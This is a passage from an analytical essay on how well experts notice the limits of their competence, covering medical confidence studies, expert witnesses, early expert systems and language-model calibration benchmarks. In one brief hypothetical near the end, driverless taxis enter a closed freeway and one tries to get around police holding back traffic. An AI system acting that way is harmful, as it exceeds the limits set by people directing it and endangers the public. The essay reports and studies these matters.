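The published percentages also allow a rough estimate of how often each group would have sought help when they needed it and when they didn't.

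| | Students | Residents | Faculty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis on the list | 26% | 44% | 50% |
| Would seek help, all cases | 85% | 63% | 60% |
| Would seek help when wrong | 93% | 73% | 74% |
| Would seek help when right | 63% | 50% | 46% |

By this estimate, faculty internists would have sought help with about three quarters of the cases they got wrong, a much higher share than Meyer's study would suggest. But they would also have sought it for nearly half the cases they got right. Friedman told Today's Hospitalist that unneeded help can do harm, because it may lead a physician to abandon a correct diagnosis. Friedman worried more about physicians who are wrong and see no need for help, since they may also resist evidence against their view.

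Friedman and colleagues used the wish for help as their measure of confidence, so they couldn't test whether doubt leads people to ask for help. An internist who seriously doubted her diagnosis but would never have asked a colleague would have counted as confident.

### Doubt and action measured separately

In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021) had 117 internal medicine residents in the Netherlands and the United States diagnose eight written cases. The residents then looked at each patient's history again, rated their confidence from 0 to 100% and separately said whether they had wanted additional resources.

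The residents' confidence averaged 12 points higher when they were right than when they were wrong. But they wanted extra resources in 59% of the cases they got right and 68% of those they got wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. Their doubts gave some indication of their errors, but this hardly influenced their decisions to look for help. Perhaps many check things out of habit, whether or not they feel unsure.

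The researchers also tried to trick the residents by having them first review cases that resembled some of the later ones but had a different diagnosis. The trick mostly failed, but the 28 residents who fell for it took an average of 115 seconds to reach the planted diagnosis, the same time residents took to reach correct ones. Residents who made other mistakes took 136 seconds. The tricked group is too small for this to be more than a hint, but it fits the idea that people don't hesitate over a wrong answer that comes readily to mind.

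In *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology* (Helm, Baroz and colleagues, 2026), nearly 70 medical students, dermatology residents and board-certified dermatologists looked at photographs of skin conditions. For each photograph, they chose among three diagnoses, rated their confidence, and then chose a next step: do nothing, order tests, consult someone or treat.

The team calculated two correlations for each participant. The first, between confidence and being right, measures resolution. The second, between confidence and the choice to act or do nothing, shows whether confidence guided the decision. Both range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

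| | Students | Residents | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence and being right | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Confidence and the next step | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.53 |

Both of the students' figures could be due to chance. The students sometimes chose to consult when they felt sure, and sometimes let a case go when they felt unsure. The dermatologists' decisions followed their confidence much more closely, so experience seems to strengthen both confidence and its link to action. The second correlation is a crude measure of help-seeking, though, because "acting" includes treating the patient. A dermatologist who confidently prescribes a cream and one who doubtfully phones a colleague both count as acting.

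Ten of the photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Participants identified it 62.8% of the time and misdiagnosed it about 37% of the time. In about a third of the misdiagnosed cases, or 12.1% of all melanoma cases, they chose to do nothing. In the rest they chose a test, a consultation or a treatment, and a test or a consultation could have led someone to find the cancer. Participants didn't have the patient's history or a magnified view of the skin, which dermatologists would have had in practice.

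Helm and colleagues also cite a study by Clayton and colleagues, which found that pathologists whose confidence better separated their right diagnoses from their wrong ones tended to ask for second opinions on the ones they had got wrong. This is about the clearest evidence in the medical literature that judging one's own accuracy well leads to asking for help, at least in the pathologists' own field.

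### How people hedge when the form lets them

Yanatma and Kaya (2026), in *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination*, surveyed 206 anesthesiology residents in Türkiye about the rules for declaring brain death, the irreversible loss of all brain function. Residents could hedge their answers. For each of ten statements, they could answer "true" or "false" and mark that answer "confident" or "not confident", or they could choose "I do not know". They also made decisions about three clinical vignettes in much the same format.

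Residents were right in 90.8% of the answers they marked as confident and 63.3% of the rest. They were underconfident overall, answering 80.9% of the questions correctly but expressing confidence in only 64.2% of their answers. Yet "I do not know" made up only 4.4% of all answers, and no resident gave it on any of the vignettes, although a third of the residents got one of those wrong.

The gap between 90.8% and 63.3% somewhat overstates how well the residents judged their own answers, because Yanatma and Kaya counted "I do not know" as an unconfident wrong answer. Without those responses, about 72% of the unconfident answers were correct. This is still well below 90.8%, so the residents' hedges did indicate a higher chance of error.

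When residents failed to answer a question correctly, they gave a wrong answer marked as unconfident about 46% of the time, said "I do not know" about 23% of the time, and were confidently wrong about 31% of the time. They therefore gave some warning in roughly seven failures out of ten, close to the three quarters for faculty internists in Friedman's study. About two thirds of those warnings were doubts attached to an answer, which a colleague reading only the "true" or "false" would have missed.

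Half the residents made at least one confident error, and these errors clustered on a few points. In the most common one, 14.6% of the residents were sure that a limb movement should halt the process, although spinal reflexes can move a brain-dead patient's limbs. Residents who had received formal teaching were confidently wrong as often as those who had not.

### A neighboring field

All of those physicians were working within their own specialty or training for it. Lakhlifi and colleagues tested French-speaking medical students and doctors on medical statistics, a different field that doctors can't avoid. Of the 898 participants, 681 attempted the hardest exercise, which asked how likely someone with a positive COVID-19 test is to have the disease.

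The test in the exercise detected 90% of infections and correctly cleared 99% of healthy people. If 40 in every 10,000 people are infected, the test will be positive for 36 of them and for about 100 of the 9,960 healthy people. Only 36 of the 136 people who test positive, or about 26%, are infected.

Just 15% of participants came close to that figure. Almost half answered 90% or 99%, which they had seen or could work out from the question. Participants then said whether they would look up more information or ask for help with a similar problem in real life.

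| Answer | Average confidence (0–100) | Would seek help |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 86 | 71.6% |
| Wrong, by giving 90% or 99% | 84 (for 90%), 93 (for 99%) | 74.6% |
| Wrong in some other way | 71 | 84.0% |

People who mistook a familiar figure for the answer were about as confident as those who answered correctly, and about as willing to ask for help. People who made other errors seem to have realized that they were struggling, and more of them wanted help. A cardiologist misled by the familiar features of a lung case might, like the first group, see no special reason to ask.

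The comparison has limits. More than half of those who attempted the exercise were students, and some of the physicians did research and so knew more statistics than most. The high percentages may also overstate how many participants would actually seek help. Nearly three quarters of those who were right and very sure of it said they would seek help anyway, which suggests that many gave the answer expected of a conscientious doctor.

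### Why the studies seem to disagree

Meyer's figures are compatible with those of Staal and colleagues, who found that physicians' confidence responds to their accuracy, although Meyer's study is often cited to show that it hardly does. Meyer's team averaged confidence over all the easier cases, including the 45% that internists got wrong, and separately over all the harder ones. If internists had rated their confidence at 7.9 whenever they were right and 6.3 whenever they were wrong, however hard the case was, their averages would have been the ones Meyer reported: 7.2 for the easier cases and 6.4 for the harder ones.

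A gap of 1.6 points out of 10 is slightly larger than the 12 points out of 100 that Staal and colleagues found. Both studies are consistent with physicians being a little less sure when they are wrong. Meyer's averages don't prove that the internists were less confident when wrong, or that their confidence was useless, but they do show that confidence dropped far too little to match the fall in accuracy.

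Some cases are hard because test results are missing. Friedman's summaries often left out biopsies or scans that would have settled the diagnosis, and a physician can see that a biopsy is missing. Other cases, like the breathless patient's, are hard because they look like a different illness.

In *Unexplained complaints in primary care* (2013), 100 primary care physicians in Israel considered five patients chosen because their symptoms fitted no recognizable pattern. They proposed an average of 22 different diagnoses per patient and rated their confidence at only 4.3 out of 10. In 87% of responses they chose to test, consult, prescribe or send the patient to the emergency department, and in 13% they chose simply to see the patient again later. Their confidence was much lower than in Meyer's harder cases, where the average stayed at 6.4, though the physicians and the scales also differed.

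The answer format may explain why medical students seemed to recognize their limits in Friedman's study but not in Helm's. Friedman's students had to come up with their own diagnoses, and a student who can't think of any knows she is struggling. Helm's students always had three diagnoses on the screen, so they could pick a plausible one and feel reasonably sure of it.

Career stage also matters because trainees work under supervision, where asking for help is routine and being unsure carries less shame. Yanatma and Kaya found that residents in their third year or later expressed confidence in 72.9% of their answers, compared with 44.8% for more junior residents. The two groups were about equally reliable when confident, but the senior residents made slightly more confident errors overall because they were confident much more often.

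### What it costs to be unsure

Outside a study, an expert who doubts herself has to weigh what other people will think. In Scientific American's *Finding the Right Confidence Interval*, the physician Ilana Yurkiewicz writes that medical training rewards certainty. Teachers tell students to stand by their opinions and to "fake it" until they make it. Yurkiewicz writes that many students get feedback that they should act more confident, even when they are wrong or unsure. On ward rounds, where senior doctors and trainees discuss patients together, the most confident person's view can prevail because nobody junior wants to object.

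This is one physician's account, and it doesn't measure how many doctors keep their doubts to themselves. Doctors sometimes have good reason to appear more confident than they are, since frightened patients want a doctor who seems to know what to do. But a doctor who hides her uncertainty from patients may get used to hiding it from colleagues who could help.

A survey of Massachusetts physicians, *Physicians' experiences and beliefs regarding informal consultation* (1998), found that generalists asked for informal consultations a median of three times a week and specialists once. Generalists may reach the limits of their knowledge more often because they see a wider range of patients. Specialists may also find it harder to ask because other people come to them for answers. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

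Legal risk can discourage doctors from asking colleagues for informal advice. These consultations usually leave no record, and the colleague hasn't examined the patient. The Society of Hospital Medicine's *The Dangers of Curbside Consults… and Why We Need Them* reports that risk managers dislike them because they sometimes play a part in lawsuits. Consultants dislike them too, because they may give wrong advice if they hear incomplete facts, and because they aren't paid for it.

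Fear of a lawsuit can lead doctors to order a test or refer a patient they could have managed. *Unexplained complaints in primary care* lists this fear among the likely reasons why physicians prefer doing something to watching and waiting. Doctors with the same doubt can also act differently because of temperament. Thomas Sequist, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, told CRICO that emergency physicians who dislike risk admit more patients with chest pain than those who tolerate it.

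In the United States, the parties to a court case pay their own expert witnesses. The philosopher Mark Satta observes in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) that this may tempt experts to go beyond their field in order to say what the paying side wants. An expert who is tempted in this way may still know where her competence ends.

### Saying so, or saying nothing

The philosopher Mikkel Gerken has proposed a guideline for experts who speak outside their field, as Ballantyne's trespassers do. If an audience is likely to take what they say as expert testimony, or could reasonably do so, the experts should make clear that it isn't. In one of Gerken's examples, a local news station interviews a meteorologist about global warming and asks what it will do to marine life. She specializes in the composition of the atmosphere, so she may answer, but she should add that the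 question is outside her expertise.

Gerken gives a moral reason for this. It is wrong to put people in a position where they are likely to form false beliefs if one can easily avoid it, and adding a short disclaimer is easy.

Satta points out that the guideline can be read in two ways. The disclaimer could make the trespass acceptable, just as the owner's permission makes it acceptable to walk across private land. Or it could only make a wrong less bad. Satta compares this second reading to the case of a hit-and-run driver, who ought to call an ambulance while driving away but is still guilty of leaving.

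Satta argues that neither reading is strict enough for a courtroom. Gerken's second example is a psychologist who studies color vision and who, while testifying as an expert, comments on the defendant's troubled social environment. Satta thinks she should say nothing about it at all, because expert witnesses should make no claim outside their field that normally only a qualified expert could make.

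Satta gives two reasons why a disclaimer works less well in court than on television. First, jurors sit through hours of testimony, and they will remember that the court presented someone as an expert more easily than which remarks she qualified. Second, the court's own rules contradict the disclaimer. An expert witness may only give opinions she is qualified to give, so if the judge lets her continue, that is evidence that she is qualified. Television has no such rule, so a disclaimer can work there.

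Gerken's guideline also depends on experts noticing that they have left their field. A cardiologist on the witness stand who has mistaken lung disease for heart failure will see no reason to disclaim expertise. Courts try to deal with this by having judges and opposing lawyers check expert testimony. Under Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a witness must qualify as an expert through "knowledge, skill, experience, training, or education", and the testimony must come from applying reliable methods to sufficient facts. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* in 1993, judges have considered whether other scientists have tested and reviewed those methods. Opposing lawyers can object or cross-examine. Satta complains that scholars of evidence law have concentrated on the methods and paid less attention to whether the witness is an expert in the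 relevant field.

Outside checks on experts can fail too. In 1988 Curtis Weeks, a Texas prisoner with HIV, spat in a guard's face during an escape attempt. Saliva does not transmit HIV, but a jury convicted Weeks of attempted murder, and three higher courts upheld the verdict. The trial court had admitted four witnesses as experts on HIV. One was a psychologist with no medical training, and another was an orthopedic surgeon who had read about AIDS on her own. Both testified that spitting could infect someone. The only witness who had directed research on HIV testified for the defense that the virus in saliva is inactive.

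Satta allows that the psychologist and the surgeon may have testified in bad faith, so the case doesn't show whether they knew they were out of their depth. It does show that a formal limit is only as good as the people enforcing it. (The trial was in a state court and took place before *Daubert*, so the federal standards did not apply.)

Satta thinks judges and lawyers could have caught both of these witnesses by checking their credentials. The remaining witness, an infectious disease physician, was a harder case. He described the chance of HIV infection from spitting as "low but certainly not zero". He belonged to the right branch of medicine, but nothing in the record suggests he had ever done research on HIV, and he may not have known that the virus is inactive in saliva. Satta would have let him testify and left any gap in his knowledge to cross-examination. Checking credentials evidently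 works best for catching experts who have gone far outside their field, and those experts are also the most likely to notice it themselves.

### Rules that do not wait for doubt

Nobody seems to have directly compared such rules with experts' own sense of their limits. The closest possible comparison is how many errors each would bring to someone else's attention.

Based on estimates from Friedman's study, faculty internists who followed their own sense of when they needed help would have sought it in 60% of cases, which would have exposed 74% of their errors. Reviewing a random 60% of cases would have exposed about 60% of the errors, so their doubt was only somewhat useful. Reviewing every case would have exposed all the errors, including the quarter that the internists felt no need to ask about, but would have meant reviewing two thirds more cases. Friedman drew a similar conclusion about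 software that advises physicians. If it gives advice only when they ask, it will miss many cases in which they need it, but if it gives advice constantly, they will have to read through much that they don't need.

Patients can also seek a second opinion themselves, without their doctor having any doubt. *Evaluation of Outcomes From a National Patient-initiated Second-opinion Program* (Meyer, Singh and Graber, 2015) studied patients who did this, and the second opinion changed the diagnosis or treatment of more than 40% of them. However, the study couldn't show how often the new opinion was right, and patients who seek one presumably have more doubtful diagnoses than most.

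The decision to refer a patient to a specialist is usually left to the referring doctor. A rule such as "send lung disease to a lung specialist" doesn't help a cardiologist who thinks she is treating heart failure. A better rule would depend on something she can observe without knowing the diagnosis, such as whether the patient has improved after a set time on treatment. In an account by Mayo Clinic, its researcher James Naessens makes the related point that health systems need to provide specialist care for undiagnosed problems. If patients need a clear diagnosis to see a specialist, those whose doctors are most confused will have the most trouble seeing one.

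Supervision has a similar weakness if trainees decide when to call. The senior residents in Türkiye, who expressed confidence far more often than the juniors, would presumably call less. They also knew more, so this would usually be right, but a supervisor who waited for their calls would hear about fewer of their mistakes.

Turkish law requires two physicians to agree on a diagnosis of brain death, whether or not either has any doubt. How well this works depends on the kind of mistake. In Yanatma and Kaya's survey, 9.7% of residents were confidently wrong about whether to test a patient whose body was too cold for a valid result. If two physicians each made that mistake at the same rate and independently, both would make it about 1% of the time. But either physician can stop the process, so the chance of wrongly stopping it because of a spinal reflex would rise from 14.6% with one physician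 to about 27% with two.

That is a sensible trade, because wrongly declaring someone dead is much worse than a delay. But the safeguard relies on the two physicians making different mistakes, and colleagues who learned from the same lectures may well share a misconception. The law reduces this risk by requiring one physician to be a neurologist or neurosurgeon and the other a specialist in anesthesiology or intensive care.

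## Whether noticing is what makes human failure more graceful

A rule that brings in a second physician is based on the assumption that the first can be wrong without knowing it. Many people would still rather have a human expert than a machine in an unfamiliar situation, because they expect the human to slow down, hedge or call someone while the machine carries on as before. Computer scientists call the machine's pattern brittleness, a sharp, unannounced fall in performance just outside the familiar range. The human pattern is graceful degradation, a gradual or well-signalled loss of performance.

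Experts must notice that they have left their competence before they can signal it, but their performance can decline gradually without their noticing. A cardiologist, for example, might handle many lung cases correctly without ever suspecting that she had left her field. Humans could therefore fail more gracefully than machines even if they are poor at recognizing their limits.

### Expert systems and their scope

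The contrast goes back to expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to new cases. *Applied Artificial Intelligence* (Davis and Lenat, 1981), the slides for a conference talk, lists more than thirty, for tasks ranging from diagnosing infections to configuring computers.

One of these programs, PUFF, diagnosed lung disorders with 55 if-then rules. Under a typical rule, if a patient had at least a mild obstruction of the airways and a mild defect in diffusion (the passage of gas from the lungs into the blood), and two measures of lung volume were above set limits, there was "strongly suggestive evidence (.9)" of emphysema. The 0.9 presumably reflected a specialist's experience with lung patients, but the program would attach it to anyone whose numbers met the conditions, without checking whether they belonged to the group the specialist had in mind.

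PUFF used exhaustive back-chaining. It started from the possible conclusions, looked for rules that would establish each one, and checked whether the patient's data met their conditions. It could not reach a diagnosis that had no rule. The cardiologist who thinks only of heart failure has a similar problem, although she knows about lung disease.

Davis and Lenat listed missing data and missing rules among the sources of uncertainty, and halting, asking and guessing among the ways to cope with incomplete information. If a rule calls for a blood test, a program can detect that the result is missing, but it has nothing comparable to detect when the rule itself is missing.

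Some of the programs even used knowledge about their own knowledge. TEIRESIAS worked alongside MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections and meningitis with 400 rules. One TEIRESIAS rule was that, for patients with weakened defenses against infection, MYCIN should probably try rules that mentioned pseudomonas before rules that mentioned klebsiella (both are bacteria). This is a sort of metacognition, but it only helps the program decide which rules to try first, not recognize that the patient has no infection.

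The usual way of testing these programs could not expose the problem. In one test, eight experts rated the treatments that MYCIN, five faculty members and several others recommended for ten patients with meningitis. MYCIN scored 52 out of 80, the faculty members between 34 and 50, and a student 24. Every case was within MYCIN's field, so the test could not show how the program handled cases outside it.

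Davis and Lenat listed "Narrow domain of expertise" and "Limited self-knowledge (scope, limitations)" as separate items on a slide about the state of the art. A program could overcome either limitation without overcoming the other. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) observed that expert systems often succeeded because of their narrow focus, and thought human experts had more breadth and flexibility. People could have that breadth and flexibility without knowing where their ability ends.

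### Common sense and colleagues

In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, Brachman and Levesque (2021) blame the brittleness of AI systems on the field's focus on expertise. When a person's expertise runs out, they still have common sense, the ability to use everyday experience to achieve practical goals. A cardiologist who treats lung disease as heart failure still knows that a patient who keeps getting worse should be re-examined.

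Lenat spent much of his later career trying to give machines this kind of knowledge. His project, Cyc, collected millions of facts, such as that people who die stay dead. By 2019 it also had more than 1,100 procedures for reasoning with them. Brachman and Levesque think Cyc still lacked common sense, because common sense also requires applying the right fact at the right moment. They wrote before the current language models, which handle many everyday questions, so missing facts are now a weaker explanation of machine failure.

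Noticing does have a role in their account of how common sense works. Much of what people do is routine, and they propose that common sense takes over when something unusual interrupts it. If common sense can't explain what happened or suggest what to do, people turn to slower analysis. Moulton's surgeons shifted from automatic work to effortful attention in much the same way.

A person can notice that something is odd without noticing that they have left their competence. A driver who sees water across the road stops because of the water and needn't think about the limits of her driving skill. Common sense therefore depends on paying attention to the world, and may need little or no self-monitoring.

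To fall back on knowledge from outside a problem's field, people also have to think of it, and they often don't. *Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) describes a 1980 study by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak in which participants had to destroy a stomach tumor with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at it from different directions. Some participants had first read about a general who captured a fortress by splitting his army among several mined roads. In one experiment, only 3 of 15 found the solution when nobody told them that the story was relevant. In another, the experimenters told participants to use the story, and all of them found the solution.

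Human experts may also fail more gracefully than machines because other people catch their mistakes, whether or not the experts notice them. A nurse, pharmacist or colleague may spot an error that a physician missed, and patients come back when treatment fails. If this explains most of the difference, a machine in the same position would fail about as gracefully as the physician, and a physician working alone would fail much less gracefully than people expect.

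### What noticing is worth

A simple calculation shows why it is hard to tell these explanations apart. Suppose an expert or a machine faces 100 unfamiliar cases. An error costs 10, and a referral costs 1 whether or not it was necessary. Assume that whoever receives a referred case gets it right. Then:

Loss = 10 × (W − R) + 1 × (R + Q)

Here W is the number of cases the expert or machine would get wrong, R is how many of those it refers, and Q is how many it refers unnecessarily.

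| | Errors not referred | Referrals | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: would get 50 wrong, refers 30 of those and 10 others | 20 | 40 | 240 |
| Machine: would get 50 wrong, never refers | 50 | 0 | 500 |
| Machine: would get 24 wrong, never refers | 24 | 0 | 240 |
| Machine: would get 50 wrong, refers 40 at random | 30 | 40 | 340 |
| Machine: would get 50 wrong, refers everything | 0 | 100 | 100 |

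The person does much better than the equally accurate machine that never refers, but no better than the machine that errs only 24 times, so noticing and accuracy can substitute for each other. The other explanations could also produce the same total. A machine that makes 50 errors and never refers would lose 240 if common sense reduced the average loss per error to 4.8, or if colleagues caught 26 of the errors before they caused harm. Someone who saw only the totals couldn't tell which of these had happened.

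The person, who refers 40 cases, saves 260 compared with the machine that never refers. A machine that referred 40 cases at random would save 160, so only the remaining 100 comes from choosing the right cases to refer.

The last row of the table has the lowest loss. With these weights for errors and referrals, a referral is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above one in ten. The person is wrong on a third of the 60 cases they keep, so they would do better to refer all 100. This would only require them to recognize that the whole batch was unfamiliar, not to know which cases they would get wrong. Unfamiliarity should be easier to recognize in a remote field than in an adjoining one.

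Noticing also becomes less valuable as accuracy rises. If the machine that errs 24 times noticed as well as the person does, referring 60% of its would-be errors and 20% of the other cases, its loss would fall from 240 to about 126. That is a reduction of 114, compared with 260 for the person. With fewer than about 4 errors in 100 cases, referring at those rates would increase the loss.

The tie between the person and the more accurate machine depends on the losses assigned. If each error meant a loss of 100, the person would lose 2,040 and the machine 2,400. At 2 per error, the person would lose 80 and the machine 48. Noticing matters most where mistakes cause very large losses and asking for help causes small ones.

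### Whether skill declines slowly

The machine that errs only 24 times resembles an expert whose skill declines slowly outside their field. Such an expert could be fairly safe there even if they rarely noticed they were outside it. Kilov collects evidence that human expertise is often more brittle than this. He argues that if brittle human expertise counts as intelligence, an artificial system made of many specialized modules should count too.

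Some of Kilov's examples come from adjoining fields. Neurologists do poorly on heart cases, according to a 2002 study by Rikers and colleagues. Skill at one surgical procedure doesn't carry over even to closely related ones. In another study, surgeons' years of practice and the number of keyhole operations they had done didn't predict how well they did on a simulator of that kind of surgery, but experience with the same simulator did. That result may reflect the simulator more than the surgeons' skill, because Kilov also cites research showing that simulator scores are a poor guide to performance on patients.

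His example from a remote field is a 1998 study in which radiologists searched pictures like those in the *Where's Waldo?* books. They did no better or worse than other people, so however steeply their skill fell, it fell only to the ordinary human level, whereas a program like PUFF has no such level to fall back on.

These results show that skill drops, but not how steeply. To tell a gradual decline from a sudden one, researchers would need to test the same experts in their own field, a neighboring field and a remote one. They would also need a suitable comparison group, because neurologists who did worse than cardiologists on heart cases might still do better than general physicians or students, which would be a fairly gentle decline. Wineburg's historians did better than students on a period that many of them didn't specialize in. Tetlock's forecasters predicted events about as well outside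 their specialties as inside them.

Kilov's strongest evidence is that experts sometimes do worse than beginners when their own field changes. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, the better players had more trouble adapting. Expert accountants struggled more than novices to apply a tax law that had replaced an old one. Both groups presumably knew that the rules had changed, since they had to work with the new ones. This warned them that their habits might mislead them, but the habits still got in the way. Noticing alone doesn't help much when an expert has to carry on instead of passing the problem to someone else.

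Some chess experts seem to have noticed nothing. After solving four puzzles that shared a pattern, they applied it to a fifth and overlooked a better solution that less experienced players found.

Kilov suggests that experts still look flexible because they have met many variations and learned a separate response to each. A situation that seems new to an observer can therefore be familiar to the expert. If he is right, some of what looks like graceful failure isn't failure, because the expert is still within their competence. Human experts might then fail as abruptly as machines when they exceed their competence, but exceed it less often.

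This evidence doesn't include the experts' confidence, so it can't show whether those whose skill dropped most noticed the drop. It does make slow decline in skill an unreliable general explanation for graceful failure. Skill seems to decline gradually where neighboring problems call for the same methods, as in reading historical documents, and steeply where it consists of responses to particular patterns.

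### Driverless cars at a road closure

Brachman and Levesque use self-driving cars as an example of machines with no common sense to fall back on. A machine can fail for lack of common sense and still be safer than people on average. Suppose several driverless taxis from one company enter a stretch of freeway closed for construction, and one tries to get around police cars holding back traffic. Nobody is hurt, but the state bars the company's cars from freeways.

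Most human drivers would stop for the police without knowing anything about the roadworks ahead. Yet the taxis might still have the better safety record. The driverless taxi company Waymo, for example, reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. Such cars could handle some unusual situations badly and still injure fewer people overall, like the machine in the table that never refers but makes fewer errors.

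Because a crash record averages over mostly routine driving, it doesn't show how the cars compare with people at closures, floods or accident scenes, where a person's ability to notice something odd should matter most. The taxis' behavior at the closure also wouldn't show whether the software detected nothing unusual or detected the closure but had no suitable response.

In this example several cars make the same mistake. This is a particular danger of machines that share software, because a gap in the program affects every car that runs it. Human drivers differ, so if one drives past the cones, the next may still stop.

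The state's ban makes up for the cars' lack of caution. It is something like a rule to refer every case of one type, because it requires no judgment about individual roads, and it still lets the cars operate on city streets. That would be a fairly graceful response to failure, but it would come from an institution rather than the cars.

### Human and model confidence

Noticing could explain why people fail more gracefully than machines only if people are better at it. Researchers can check this by comparing language models' stated confidence with their accuracy, as they do with people.

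In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) preregistered their analysis, then tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The models answered questions on general knowledge, science, logic and reading, and judged whether answers the researchers supplied were true. On average they stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles and when judging the supplied answers, about half of which were false. On the science and reading questions, where the models did very well, all but the smallest were underconfident.

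The team also wrote a test, LifeEval, that let them vary the difficulty and keep everything else the same. They give a model a person's sex and minimum age, and the model estimates the person's age at death and the probability that this estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the real probability. For estimates that had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the real probability was 9.6%. For estimates within 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%.

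People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues took the human comparison from earlier research and did not test people themselves. The resemblance is also weaker evidence of a shared way of thinking than it might seem. As in Moore and Healy's theory, any judge whose confidence is a noisy guide to accuracy will tend to show the effect, whatever produces the confidence.

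In a rough comparison, the models' confidence seems to have responded far more to difficulty than internists' confidence did. Between the easiest and hardest LifeEval questions, the real probability fell by 82 points and the models' confidence by 46. Between the easier and harder cases in Meyer's study, internists' accuracy fell by about 50 points and their confidence by only 0.8 on a ten-point scale. But difficulty was easier to recognize in the models' questions, because guessing within one year is obviously harder than guessing within twenty, while the internists' hard cases could look ordinary.

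The average also hides large differences between models. Michael and colleagues calculated how steeply each model's overconfidence rose with difficulty. A value near 0 means that confidence fell along with accuracy, and a value near 1 means that confidence hardly moved. Reasoning models averaged 0.168 and ordinary chat models averaged 0.732. Claude Haiku 3, a chat model from 2024, scored 0.996, with an average confidence of about 80%. Its confidence varied almost as little between questions as PUFF's 0.9 did between patients. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 0.053. This kind of brittleness therefore varies even among language models, so it is not a fixed property of machines.

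Later research has also found more overconfidence on difficult material. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared 12 models on standard and hard tasks. The models' stated confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average on the standard tasks and 42 on the hard ones. How much a model appears to notice depends partly on what researchers ask it, since on the standard tasks every model gave a lower estimate of success when asked about its ability than when asked about its confidence.

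The most accurate model doesn't necessarily give the best warning of its mistakes. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the Brier score to evaluate the stated confidence of 15 leading models, and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models were reasonably accurate but still scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random and assigns each guess its true chance of being right.

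Researchers disagree about how closely any of this resembles human metacognition. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys studies that reach opposite conclusions about whether models can usefully judge their own answers. It also cites the view of Mark Steyvers, who co-wrote the survey, and Megan Peters that models still differ from people in important ways, including how much feedback and training improve this ability and whether it carries over from one task to another. Whether it carries over matters a great deal for an expert or a machine that has just moved into a new field.

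### Separating noticing from everything else

To show that noticing makes human failure more graceful, researchers would have to vary how well people notice while holding constant their accuracy, their common sense and the help available to them. None of the work described here does this. Kilov's examples cover performance but not confidence, and Michael and colleagues measured confidence in models that had no option to refer anything to someone else. A driverless taxi company's crash record reflects the combined effects of its software, its regulators and the roads its cars use.

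A person and a machine will rarely be equally accurate, which complicates even a simple comparison of how well they notice. Liu and colleagues describe a measure from psychology that adjusts for this, called the M-ratio:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

The M-ratio is meta-d′, which measures how well someone's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, divided by d′, which measures how well they do the task. It shows how good their confidence is for someone at their level of skill, so an expert and a novice could have the same M-ratio even though the expert's confidence was much more informative. The ratio would let researchers compare how well people and machines notice, but it wouldn't show how much harm noticing prevents.

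To measure how much noticing helps, researchers could record which cases an expert referred, then calculate what would have happened if the expert had referred the same number at random, as in the example above. Estimates from Friedman's study of faculty internists allow a rough version. Out of 100 difficult cases, the internists would have got 50 wrong, and would have sought help with 37 of those and 23 of the others. Using the point values above, they would lose 190 points, compared with 260 if they sought help with 60 random cases and 500 if they never sought it. Of the 310 points they saved, 240 came from asking for help so often and 70 from knowing when to ask.

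That comparison may understate the role of noticing. The internists might have asked so often because they recognized that the cases were difficult overall. An experiment could isolate the effect of noticing by giving people and machines the same mix of familiar cases and cases from neighboring fields. Each would answer every case and separately choose which to refer. Researchers could then apply the person's referrals to the machine's answers, and vice versa. If noticing explains why people fail more gracefully, the machine's losses should fall sharply when a person chooses which of its cases to refer. If they hardly change, accuracy, common sense or other people's help must explain more of the difference.

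## Whether language models register that they do not know

An experiment like that needs a machine that sometimes declines to answer. Current language models do, but some decline far more readily than others. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test by the AI evaluation company Artificial Analysis, consists of factual questions about business, law, health, science, the humanities and software. The most accurate model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, gets 79% of the questions right. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it must get about 12% wrong and decline or only partly answer the other 9%.

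In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported figures for two earlier versions of Fable, from which we can work out the same breakdown:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Wrong, as a share of all answers not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 65.4% | 22% | 13% | 63.6% |
| Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 24% | 9% | 72.6% |
| Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% |

Fable 5.1 declined to answer less often than Fable 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score stayed level. Anthropic reports the same change between two of its other models, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.2 was tested on a later edition that left out questions that had become too easy, but it still made about half as many errors as Fable 5.1. It declined about as often, so most of the improvement probably came from knowing more answers.

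Artificial Analysis calls the last column the hallucination rate. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B is next at 8%, though it is tiny by current standards and presumably knows few of the answers. A model can get a low rate by declining nearly every question, so the rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, not whether it can pick out the questions it would get wrong. To test this, testers would have to make the models answer the questions they had declined, as Koriat and Goldsmith did with people.

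The net score also rewards a fair amount of guessing. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and declining leaves the score unchanged, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. With the losses assumed in the previous section, though, a machine should refer any case with more than a 10% chance of error.

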